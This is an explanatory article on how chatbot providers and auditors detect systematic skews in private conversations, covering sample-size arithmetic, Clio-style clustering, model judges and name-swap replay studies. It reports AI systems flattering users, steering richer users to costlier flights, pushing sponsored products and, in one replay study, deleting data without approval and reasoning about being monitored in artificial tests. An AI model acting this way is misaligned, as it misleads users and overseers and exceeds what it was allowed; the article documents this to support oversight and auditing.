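# Detecting systematic skews in private chatbot conversations without reading them

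## What is a systematic skew, and why can nobody see it in a single chat?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions with a large language model, a statistical model of text that generates a new reply each time. Hundreds of millions of people now ask them what to buy, how to treat an illness or what to think about a political dispute. The company that runs a chatbot, its provider, holds the logs of these conversations. The logs are private and often intimate, so hardly anyone sees any conversations but their own.

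A systematic skew is a consistent difference or lean in a chatbot's answers that shows only across many conversations. Each answer may be accurate and polite while the answers together favour one brand, one party or one sort of user. Calling this a skew doesn't mean it is wrong. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by its provider, OpenAI, notes that one can argue for some tailoring to a user's likely background, because it may serve people better, and against it, because a name is poor evidence of background. People can only debate whether a particular skew is justified once someone has established that it exists.

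### Three kinds of skew

A skew is always relative to something, and the kinds differ in the comparison that brings them out.

Comparing groups of users can reveal differences in how a chatbot treats them. For instance, when OpenAI's researchers replayed real ChatGPT prompts under different names, it used slightly friendlier and simpler language on average for female-sounding names. Apparent wealth can matter too. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI agents (models that look things up and act on a user's behalf) access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented people, all named Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every Alex made the same request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and every agent chose from the same 200 flights. The researchers then compared the average price of what each agent recommended to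 the wealthy Alexes with the average for the poor ones. Eight of the 13 agents systematically steered the wealthier users to more expensive options. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 on flights, and some agents kept to the pattern even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. The test shows that agents can behave this way, but it doesn't measure how much more real customers have paid as a result.

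If a chatbot's answers lean the same way for every user, comparing groups of users won't reveal the skew. One can instead compare the answers with a standard of neutrality, or remove one possible cause and see whether the answers change. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study that took the second approach, by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or with a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%. Most of the shifts were between clinically appropriate treatments. In a subset of free-text answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time.

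Political bias is the other familiar skew. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A second model graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or opinions stated as the chatbot's own. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal wording produced the most bias.

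Comparing the same chatbot at two dates reveals drift over time. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, as its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all starting from one default personality. The change was sudden, and large enough for OpenAI itself to call it noticeable. The same amount of flattery, added gradually over a year of updates, would be much harder to catch, because few users keep last year's answers to compare with this year's.

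### Why one conversation is not enough

The most obvious obstacle to seeing a skew in a single chat is chance, because a chatbot asked the same question twice will often give different answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by putting each of 117 real shopping questions three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results. On average, only about 18% of the products named in either of two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the count treated two spellings of one phone as two phones. Even so, a shopper who is recommended a Samsung learns very little about what the next shopper will be recommended.

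A chatbot's answers can vary and still lean steadily one way, just as a loaded die still lands on every face. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each named their top brand or entity in 70 to 76% of responses, averaged across topics. The products can change from one answer to the next while the favourite brand stays the same.

Each user sees only their own answers, so they cannot make the comparison that defines the skew. The wealthy Alex who gets a $601 business-class ticket cannot know that a poorer Alex got something cheaper. Eloundou and colleagues write that bias linked to users' names can reinforce stereotypes in aggregate while going "undetected by any single user". Expertise doesn't help much either, because a physician reading one of the Mount Sinai answers would often have found a sound treatment and no reason for suspicion.

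A single conversation can also suggest the wrong skew. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the team asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug code that relied on Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service, which looks like a chatbot promoting its owner. The team then ran 17,014 coding prompts through seven models from several companies. On speech recognition, more than 78% of the resulting programs used Google's services, and for DeepSeek-V2.5, which Google does not own, the share was 98.6%. Because models with no stake in Google shared this strong lean towards its services, the lean may largely reflect something the models had in common, perhaps the example code they learned from.

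It is therefore still unclear in many fields whether chatbots favour their owners' products in ordinary use. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* counts five sources with direct evidence on health chatbots, and finds that none establishes steering towards the owner's products or revenue.

### A worked example: 6% against 4%

Suppose a chatbot recommends its owner's paid product in 6% of relevant answers to users in group A and 4% of those to users in group B, where an answer is relevant if the user asked for something the product could supply. This example is invented, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar kind of gap in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant whose instructions encouraged but did not require it to promote sponsored airlines. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price more than half the time.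 On average, they did so for 64% of well-off users and 49% of disadvantaged ones. A 15-point gap is easy to find in a laboratory when the incentive is written into the instructions, but a 2-point gap in real traffic is harder to find.

If a user was equally likely to be in either group, one conversation in which the product comes up raises the odds that they are in group A only from 50–50 to 60–40. A user who asks five relevant questions has about a 27% chance in group A, and about 18% in group B, of seeing the product at least once, so most users in both groups never see it.

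How many conversations would settle the matter? Statisticians fix two error rates in advance. The 5% level means that, if the groups really get the same treatment, the test will raise a false alarm one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that, if the gap is real, the test will find it four times in five. For two proportions $p_A$ and $p_B$, the usual approximation for the number of relevant conversations in each group is

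$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and encode the two error rates; their sum, squared, is about 7.85. The square bracket measures the chance variation in the two groups, 0.0564 + 0.0384 = 0.0948. The gap is 0.02, which squares to 0.0004. Hence

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0948}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}860$$

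With 1,860 relevant conversations from each group, we would expect about 112 recommendations in group A and 74 in group B. With only 100 from each, we would expect six and four, a difference that chance often produces, and the test would find the real gap only about one time in ten. Smaller skews require many more conversations because the gap is squared in the formula. Halving the gap, to 5.5% against 4.5%, roughly quadruples the requirement to about 7,450 per group.

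Most conversations have nothing to do with the product. If 1% are relevant, finding the 1,860 needed per group means searching about 186,000 conversations, or 372,000 in total. The 1% is a reasonable assumption, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations of every sort made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations. At 2%, the search would take 93,000 conversations per group. These numbers are small for a provider with hundreds of millions of users but daunting for anyone outside the company.

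The same arithmetic shows how a skew can nearly disappear in a report. As a share of all conversations, 6% and 4% of relevant answers become 6 in 10,000 and 4 in 10,000. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and it attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. A reader who wants to know how the chatbot handles political questions needs the rate among answers to those questions.

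The figure of 1,860 comes from a formula that treats conversations as independent, but fifty chats from one shopper carry less information than one chat each from fifty people. The figure also applies only to a single question chosen in advance. Testing a hundred such questions on the logs of a perfectly even-handed chatbot should produce about five false alarms.

### What "without reading them" means

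Nobody is going to read 372,000 private conversations, and most users would object to it. When a company says that it studies conversations without reading them, it usually means that a model reads every conversation and no person does. The usual instrument is a model judge, a language model that reads a conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as "does the assistant recommend the owner's product?" The answers are then counted.

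Eloundou and colleagues used a model judge to go through private ChatGPT conversations and return statistics and short descriptions of differences. They designed and checked the method on examples from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations. No human read the private conversations, so no human checked the judge's verdicts on them either. On the public examples, the judge's ratings closely matched those of human raters for gender stereotypes, but less closely for racial ones.

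Such errors increase the number of conversations needed in the running example. Suppose the judge misses one recommendation in five and wrongly reports one in 2% of the other answers. The measured rates would then be about 6.7% and 5.1% instead of 6% and 4%, and the number of relevant conversations needed per group would nearly double, to about 3,600. Worse, a judge that errs more often on one group's way of writing could show a skew where none exists.

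The phrase "without reading" leaves three questions open about any study: who or what processes the text, who sees the results and in what detail (individual verdicts, short summaries or only totals), and who holds the logs. In the OpenAI study, a model processed the text, the researchers saw aggregates, and OpenAI held the logs throughout. Removing human readers doesn't change who holds the logs, and it won't reassure someone who regards any machine inspection of private talk as surveillance.

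It also leaves the provider checking its own chatbot. An auditor, a person or body outside the provider that checks how the chatbot behaves, normally starts with no logs. This may change in the European Union, where the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The designation brings duties on independent audits and on researchers' access to data. Without such access, an auditor has to question the chatbot from outside, and the results can depend on which interface the auditor uses. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to attach either its own name or a rival's to good and bad words. On the public website, its choices favoured its own name more than 90% of the time. Through the programming interface that developers use, the preference vanished, to 51%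 against Claude and 53% against Gemini, so an auditor who had used only that interface would have reported no skew. The preference came back when the researchers added one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT.

Providers and auditors have four families of method to choose from:

- Automated clustering and classification has a model sort the provider's logs into groups of similar conversations, or label each one, so that people see only patterns and counts.
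- Differential privacy adds random noise to what the provider publishes, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change it.
- Data donation asks users to export their own chat histories and give them to researchers, who then hold logs of their own.
- Synthetic users are test accounts or scripted personas, often played by a language model, that chat with the system under audit and record what it answers.

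Each method carries two risks. The first is exposure, which means revealing information about the people who chatted, whether to the researchers, the provider's staff or readers of the published results. The second is gaming, which means making an audit's results differ from what ordinary users experience. An auditor using synthetic users controls the questions, so every conversation can be relevant, about 1,860 per group are enough, and no customer's secrets are exposed. But a provider that can recognise the test accounts can give them better answers than it gives everyone else.

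## How can millions of chats be sorted into patterns without people reading them?

A provider can look for skews in its own logs by having a language model read the conversations and pass on only the patterns. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a detailed account of such a system. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the first version. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, but the main steps remain the same.

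### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Rosa Delgado writes to a chatbot, "I run Delgado's, a two-person bakery in Tucson, and I keep losing invoices. What should I use?" The chatbot recommends a paid office assistant sold by the chatbot's owner. Rosa and what happens to her conversation below are invented, but the steps are those of the 2024 design.

The first step is facet extraction. A facet is a question asked about every conversation in a study. A simple program can answer some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, a model reads the transcript and writes an answer of at most two sentences. Anthropic's researchers instructed the model to leave out names, places, contact details and every other proper noun. If the facet is "What is the user's overall request?", Rosa's conversation shrinks to something like "The user's request is to recommend a way of keeping track of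 invoices for a small bakery." This answer omits Rosa's name, Tucson and the name of the shop. It also omits the chatbot's recommendation, because the question was only about the request, and the later steps cannot find anything that a facet leaves out.

The model doesn't always follow the instruction. In the examples Tamkin and colleagues published from WildChat, one summary mentions the video game Jailbreak and another mentions Minecraft. Neither name identifies anybody, but the slips show why the design has further safeguards.

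Next, a second, smaller model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Just as two numbers can locate a town on a map, the 768 numbers Clio used locate a sentence in a space of 768 dimensions, where sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together. Rosa's summary should be near "find billing software for a hair salon", although the two share almost no words, and farther from "write a poem about a bakery".

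The system then groups neighbouring points with k-means, a standard method from the 1950s. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, $k$, and the program places $k$ centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Take four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 10, with centres starting at 1 and 2. At first the second centre collects 2, 9 and 10, so it moves to their average, 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the first centre and switches. The centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, which gives the two groups anyone would have drawn by eye. In general, the procedure tries to make this sum small:

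$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Depending on where the centres start, the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Real conversations, unlike the four points, don't form clearly separate groups, so many boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. Anthropic may use many thousands of clusters. It doesn't publish the exact values of $k$, because a spammer could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

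The system now discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on the design, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. If Rosa's were the only bakery with lost invoices, the system would have to put her conversation in a broader cluster or drop it from the results.

For each surviving cluster, a model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. It works from 50 summaries inside the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from similar ones. Rosa's cluster might become "Recommend invoicing and bookkeeping tools for small businesses". Another model then scores the text for privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). "Advise a bakery in Tucson" would probably score 2 and be dropped, because a similar example in Anthropic's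 instructions, about a seafood restaurant in a named town, is scored 2.

Finally, a model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy by proposing broader headings, removing duplicates, assigning each cluster to a heading and renaming the headings to fit their clusters. An analyst might start at "Business operations" and work down to the invoicing tools, seeing names, descriptions and counts but never Rosa's words. Anthropic also runs a different version to enforce its rules, and a few authorised staff can trace those results back to accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains.

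### How well the 2024 version worked

Tamkin and colleagues first had people check samples from each stage. The reviewers read 200 Claude conversations alongside their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The summaries were weakest for long conversations on several topics, where the model sometimes left out requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

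In a second test, the researchers ran the whole pipeline on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics, opening questions and full conversations under each. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a similar set of conversations about 18 harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, which the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness about them and partly to overlap between the subjects.

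These conditions were favourable because Claude wrote the conversations it later sorted, each conversation had one intended topic, and the researchers supplied the correct headings for the last step. When Clio generated its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

The estimated cost was $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for reading them and writing the summaries. The estimate assumes about 750 words per conversation and 2024 prices. At that rate, searching the 372,000 conversations in the 6%-against-4% example would cost about $180. A stronger model or more facets would cost more, but cost is hardly a barrier for a provider.

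### Clusters for discovery, tallies for prevalence

The question about Rosa's request is open-ended, so the model answers in its own words and clustering sorts the answers afterwards. For a fixed facet, a model judge chooses from a list of answers, such as "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and a program counts the choices.

Open-ended clustering can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. For example, Clio revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a checklist of known abuses could easily have missed the accounts, but investigators found that they were automated and working together.

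The same freedom makes cluster sizes a poor measure of prevalence. One run might produce a cluster called "flatters the user" with 900 conversations. A second run on the same data might split it into "praises the user's writing", with 500, and "sides with the user in a quarrel", with 350, and scatter the other 50 elsewhere. The conversations haven't changed, but anyone comparing the largest cluster in each run would think flattery had nearly halved. A fixed question keeps the same definition in every run, so researchers can compare its counts across groups or months and check the judge's answers against those of people.

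Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a skew found with this kind of tally. The study began with a million conversations and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A model assigned each of these to one of nine subjects and judged whether Claude had been sycophantic. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

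To explain why Claude was more sycophantic in relationship conversations, Anthropic points out that users pushed back more often there, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% without. But pushback explains little of the gap, because these rates would produce sycophancy in only about 11% of relationship conversations, far short of 25%. Something else about those conversations must matter, perhaps that Claude hears only one side of the story, which Anthropic also suggests.

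Some studies use both kinds of facet. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Model judges rated 1.5 million conversations on fixed scales from "none" to "severe", and the researchers used those ratings to calculate how common each problem was. They then clustered descriptions of the worrying cases to learn what happened in them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

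More than 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a small share of one-level errors could change the count a great deal.

### What Anthropic warns researchers about

In August 2026 Anthropic published the advice on reading these results that it had written for outside researchers using the system. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) treats cluster names as interpretations, not measurements, and also reports a privacy audit by Imperial College London.

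One danger is asking a question that assumes there is something to find. If researchers ask Claude for a criticism of every conversation, it will find one, however small. In Anthropic's example, researchers ask about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. An auditor who asked "How does the assistant favour its owner?" would get a list of favours even if the chatbot were neutral. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option, or using a separate judge to first pick out the conversations where the question applies.

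Descriptions also tend to be too negative. Anthropic designed the system partly to catch abuse, and its instructions for naming groups of clusters say that names describing harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred". Claude also has its own habit of describing conversations negatively. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". A cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" may therefore contain many conversations in which the assistant just agreed with someone who was right.

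Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, both because of how k-means works and because Claude words its summaries differently each time. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. If Rosa had gone on to ask about a rash, her conversation might have been placed under skin complaints, and the invoices would not have been counted.

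The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to facets about the topic of a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues did not validate facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the 2024 figures in support of them. This is the most important warning for studying skews, because a skew is a pattern in the chatbot's behaviour. Researchers can't use the 94% figure, which shows that the system can tell a question about investments from one about theology, as evidence that it can tell honest agreement from flattery.

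Researchers therefore have to validate each new question about behaviour, which is difficult when nobody may read the conversations. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested each facet on ten WildChat conversations. At first the judge agreed with them only 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until it agreed on every conversation. Ten is a small sample, because a judge that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right about one time in nine, and more often if the question is repeatedly reworded to fit them. WildChat also leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

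### Clustering the chatbot's own conduct

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) sorted what Claude did, whereas most studies of this kind sort what users ask for. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and used a model to keep the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. For each of these, Claude listed the values expressed in the assistant's replies, in labels of one to four words. The researchers counted any consideration about what is good or right as a value if it guided the reply, whether or not the assistant mentioned it. For instance, if someone complains about their job and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

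This produced 3,307 different values, which the team clustered into a hierarchy with five top-level categories. Practical values made up 31.4% of all mentions, followed by values about knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%). The most common value, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4% of the conversations. A fixed facet recorded how the assistant responded to the user's values. The assistant supported those values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. The team also found rare, undesirable labels such as "dominance" and "amorality". These were possible signs of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams.

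To find out which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value and a task occurred together, $O$, with the number expected if they were unrelated, $E$:

$$r=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_{\text{value}})(1-p_{\text{task}})}}$$

The two $p$ terms are the overall shares of the value and of the task. If the two are unrelated, $r$ will usually lie between −2 and 2. Because the team tested many pairs, they ignored any $r$ below 4.33 to keep out false alarms. The value "historical accuracy" had an $r$ of 24.55 with the task of analysing controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice. The same formula can test for a skew if a group of users replaces the task.

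The evidence that the labels are right is fairly good but limited. Six reviewers checked the output on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted Claude's labels for the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases and for the type of response in 90%. However, they saw Claude's answers before judging them, which is an easier test than labelling the conversations independently, and the team did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another. Claude was also labelling its own conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness, a quality that its training emphasised.

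One of the judge's errors could look like a skew. When a user asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post, the judge too often labeled the assistant as strongly supporting the user's values, when it had only written what the user asked for. If conservatives asked for such posts more often than liberals did, the labels would make Claude look more supportive of conservatives, even if it treated both alike.

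### Finding 6% against 4%

Clustering users' requests would not reveal that the chatbot recommends its owner's paid product in 6% of relevant answers to group A and 4% to group B, because Rosa's conversation would fall among those about invoicing tools whichever product the chatbot recommended. Clustering the recommendations is more promising, but a model following the privacy instruction to leave out proper nouns would write "recommended a paid office product" for both the owner's product and a rival's. In the 2024 design, that instruction applied only to open-ended answers, so a fixed question that names the product avoids the problem.

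A workable study would therefore begin with a judge that keeps only the relevant conversations. A second fixed question would record whether the assistant recommended the product, and a third would record the user's group, which may be the hardest to establish because people seldom mention it. This order matters because the system's published tables relate only two facets at a time. When Huang and colleagues wanted to relate three, they had to draw a new sample and analyse each type of response separately.

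The sample must also be large enough. The outside researchers in 2026 each received results from about 250,000 conversations. If 1% were relevant and the groups were equal in size, each group would have 1,250, fewer than the 1,860 needed. Even with 1,860, the expected counts of 112 and 74 give an $r$ of about 2.8, which is enough for a single question chosen in advance but well below the 4.33 that Huang and colleagues required. An exploratory search with their threshold would need about 6,300 relevant conversations per group for the same 80% chance of finding the gap, more than three times as many as a single question chosen in advance.

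Finally, the judge makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that they bias the raw share of answers it reports. If people have labelled a sample, a standard correction is available, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{\hat{p}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share that the judge reports, $q_1$ is the proportion of real recommendations that it catches, and $q_0$ is the proportion of other answers that it correctly passes over. For the judge in the earlier example, $q_1$ is 0.80 and $q_0$ is 0.98, and its figures of about 6.7% and 5.1% become

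$$\frac{0.0668-0.02}{0.78}=6\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.0512-0.02}{0.78}=4\%$$

The correction restores the size of the gap but also magnifies the chance variation, so the study still needs about 3,600 relevant conversations per group. The divisor, 0.78, measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by an equivalent score when comparing rates.

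All of this assumes that the judge errs equally often on both groups. Suppose the true recommendation rate is 4% for both, but the judge wrongly reports a recommendation in 4% of group A's other answers and 2% of group B's. After the same correction, group A would appear to be at 6.5% and group B at 4%. This gap is larger than the one in the example, but it comes entirely from the judge's errors. To rule this out, someone has to measure those errors separately for each group, on conversations that people have permission to read.

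## How can a developer measure whether its chatbot treats some users differently?

A gap between two groups in the logs can arise because the groups asked for different things, even if the chatbot treats them the same. Suppose a chatbot recommends its owner's product in 8% of answers about invoicing and 2% of answers about spreadsheets, whoever asks. If invoicing makes up two thirds of group A's questions on these two topics and one third of group B's, the product will appear in 6% of the answers to A and 4% of the answers to B.

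Counterfactual replay can distinguish between the two explanations. The developer resends the same prompt with one fact about the user changed and compares the answers. Because the question is identical, any consistent difference must come from the changed fact. Outsiders can do this with invented profiles, but a developer can replay questions that users really asked.

### Replaying a message under another name

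OpenAI's 2024 study of user names is the main example. ChatGPT can store a user's name and take it into account when it answers. The researchers generated new answers to the first messages of real conversations, as if the user had a name common among American women or men, or among Black, Asian, Hispanic or White Americans. The study covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, according to *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary for general readers.

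In one published example, a chatbot received a request for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. It chose childhood education when the user had a woman's name and engineering when the user had a man's. Even a chatbot that ignored names would sometimes give this stereotypical pair of answers by chance.

The study's net harmful-stereotype rate removes this chance element. A judge model compares two answers to the same prompt and rates whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. It then rates the same answers with the woman and the man swapped. The net rate is the average of the first (forward) ratings minus the average of the second (reverse) ratings.

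The ECE prompt shows why the subtraction works. Let $p_w$ be the chance that the chatbot chooses childhood education for a woman's name, and $p_m$ the chance that it does so for a man's. The stereotyped pair then turns up with probability $p_w(1-p_m)$ and the opposite pair with probability $p_m(1-p_w)$. The difference is

$$p_w(1-p_m)-p_m(1-p_w)=p_w-p_m$$

If the chatbot ignores names and picks each meaning half the time, a quarter of the pairs will look stereotyped, a quarter will look like the reverse, and the net rate will be zero. If it chooses childhood education 60% of the time for women and 40% for men, 36% of the pairs will look stereotyped and 16% will look like the reverse. The net rate is then 20%, which equals the 20-point difference the name makes.

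This measure counts only differences that the judge recognises as harmful stereotypes. A chatbot that gave women shorter answers might score zero. The researchers therefore added a more open search, which has four steps:

1. A model reads small batches of answers and suggests ways in which those for one group differ from those for the other, such as "uses simpler language".
2. It merges suggestions that mean nearly the same thing.
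3. It goes through a much larger set of answer pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits each description better.
4. A statistical test keeps only the differences that chance is unlikely to explain.

The first two steps resemble the cluster discovery in Anthropic's system, and the last two turn the discoveries into counts. The differences can be very slight, and slight differences take many pairs to detect. If the answers to women's names were simpler in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference, the researchers would need about 2,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which a provider can generate in an afternoon.

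Replay can detect only the effects of what the developer chooses to change. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that many users never give a name and that other information probably affects the answers too. People also reveal who they are through dialect, spelling, and what they say about their work or families, all of which stays in the message when the name changes. The study therefore measures only the effect of the name, and women could still receive worse answers than men because of how they phrase their questions, even if the net rate is zero.

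### Why only the first message can be replayed

A user's second message responds to the chatbot's first answer. Suppose a woman asks for ECE projects, receives a list of finger-painting activities and writes, "No, I meant circuits." If the researchers replay the conversation under a man's name and the chatbot immediately offers circuits, her correction no longer makes sense. The first message doesn't have this problem because the user wrote it before seeing any answer.

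The restriction matters because some of the most worrying behaviour builds up slowly. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as risking a distorted view of reality, the most common pattern was escalation, in which the user sought validation, the chatbot gave it, and the user then built a larger claim on it. Replaying only the opening message would miss nearly all of this.

Developers have since found a partial way around the problem. OpenAI describes it in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report released with the model. The company cuts off a real conversation at some point and has a new model write only the next turn. Replays of its own staff's coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, would do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, monitoring showed an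 increase of similar size. In the replays, the model also almost never reasoned about being graded or monitored, which it did much more often in some of OpenAI's artificial tests.

A developer could use the same technique to compare users by changing the user's name, with or without changing the model. But the fixed part of the conversation already reflects how the chatbot treated the original user. If the chatbot had been condescending to her for ten turns, the eleventh would have the same tone under any name, so the comparison would understate the total effect.

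A developer could also have a model write the user's later replies. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests a simulator built from recorded sessions with coding agents. The simulator must reply as the real user did when the agent behaves as recorded, and as that user would have when the agent behaves differently. It adapted more faithfully than rival simulators, including one that worked only from a description of the user's goal and tended to state all its requirements in its first message. But coding sessions have clear goals, and nobody has shown that the approach works for conversations about a marriage. It would also add a source of error to a study of names, since a simulator told to play Ashley might write according to its own stereotype of Ashley, and the chatbot would then be responding to different messages as well as a different name.

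### Testing the judge on chats that people may read

The name study used a split-data design to keep people from reading private conversations. The researchers developed and checked the judge on public chats, then ran it on the private ones without changing its instructions any further. They got back generic outputs: task names, descriptions such as "general and layman-friendly language", and percentages. As a last check for private details, they examined these outputs before publishing them.

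The method is weakest in the step from public chats to private ones, since some of Anthropic's questions worked on WildChat but not on real Claude conversations. OpenAI's researchers can compare the statistics from the two sets, and a large discrepancy would be a warning. But because nobody is allowed to read the private chats, the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge had failed on them or the chats really were different.

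Providers have a third source, conversations that users submit as feedback, which Sharma and colleagues used to test their judges. These come from the provider's own users, so they are closer to the private logs than WildChat is, but people are more likely to submit feedback when something has gone unusually well or badly.

### What the name study found

Across all tasks, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of response pairs. The highest rate was above 2%, for story-writing in the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a story, the chatbot can freely choose the hero, occupation and plot, so the user's name has more room to affect the response than in a request to fix a line of code. The overall figure combines both kinds of task, so the story figure is more relevant to someone who uses a chatbot to write children's stories.

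The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards answers developers want. The biases were 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. This suggests that models learn associations between names and roles from their training text, and that reinforcement learning suppresses much of the resulting bias without necessarily removing the associations.

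These results describe models that are now old, and the figures for race are less certain than those for gender because the judge agreed less with human raters on race. If a judge misses some racial stereotypes, the measured rate will be too low. Later work gives some reason to worry about this. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 247 people classify the harmfulness of associations that language models produced. Every model tested produced harmful associations, and the models systematically missed some harms when they were the judges. The harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region. The name study used mainly English conversations and common American names, so its low rates may not hold for a user writing in Hindi or Portuguese.

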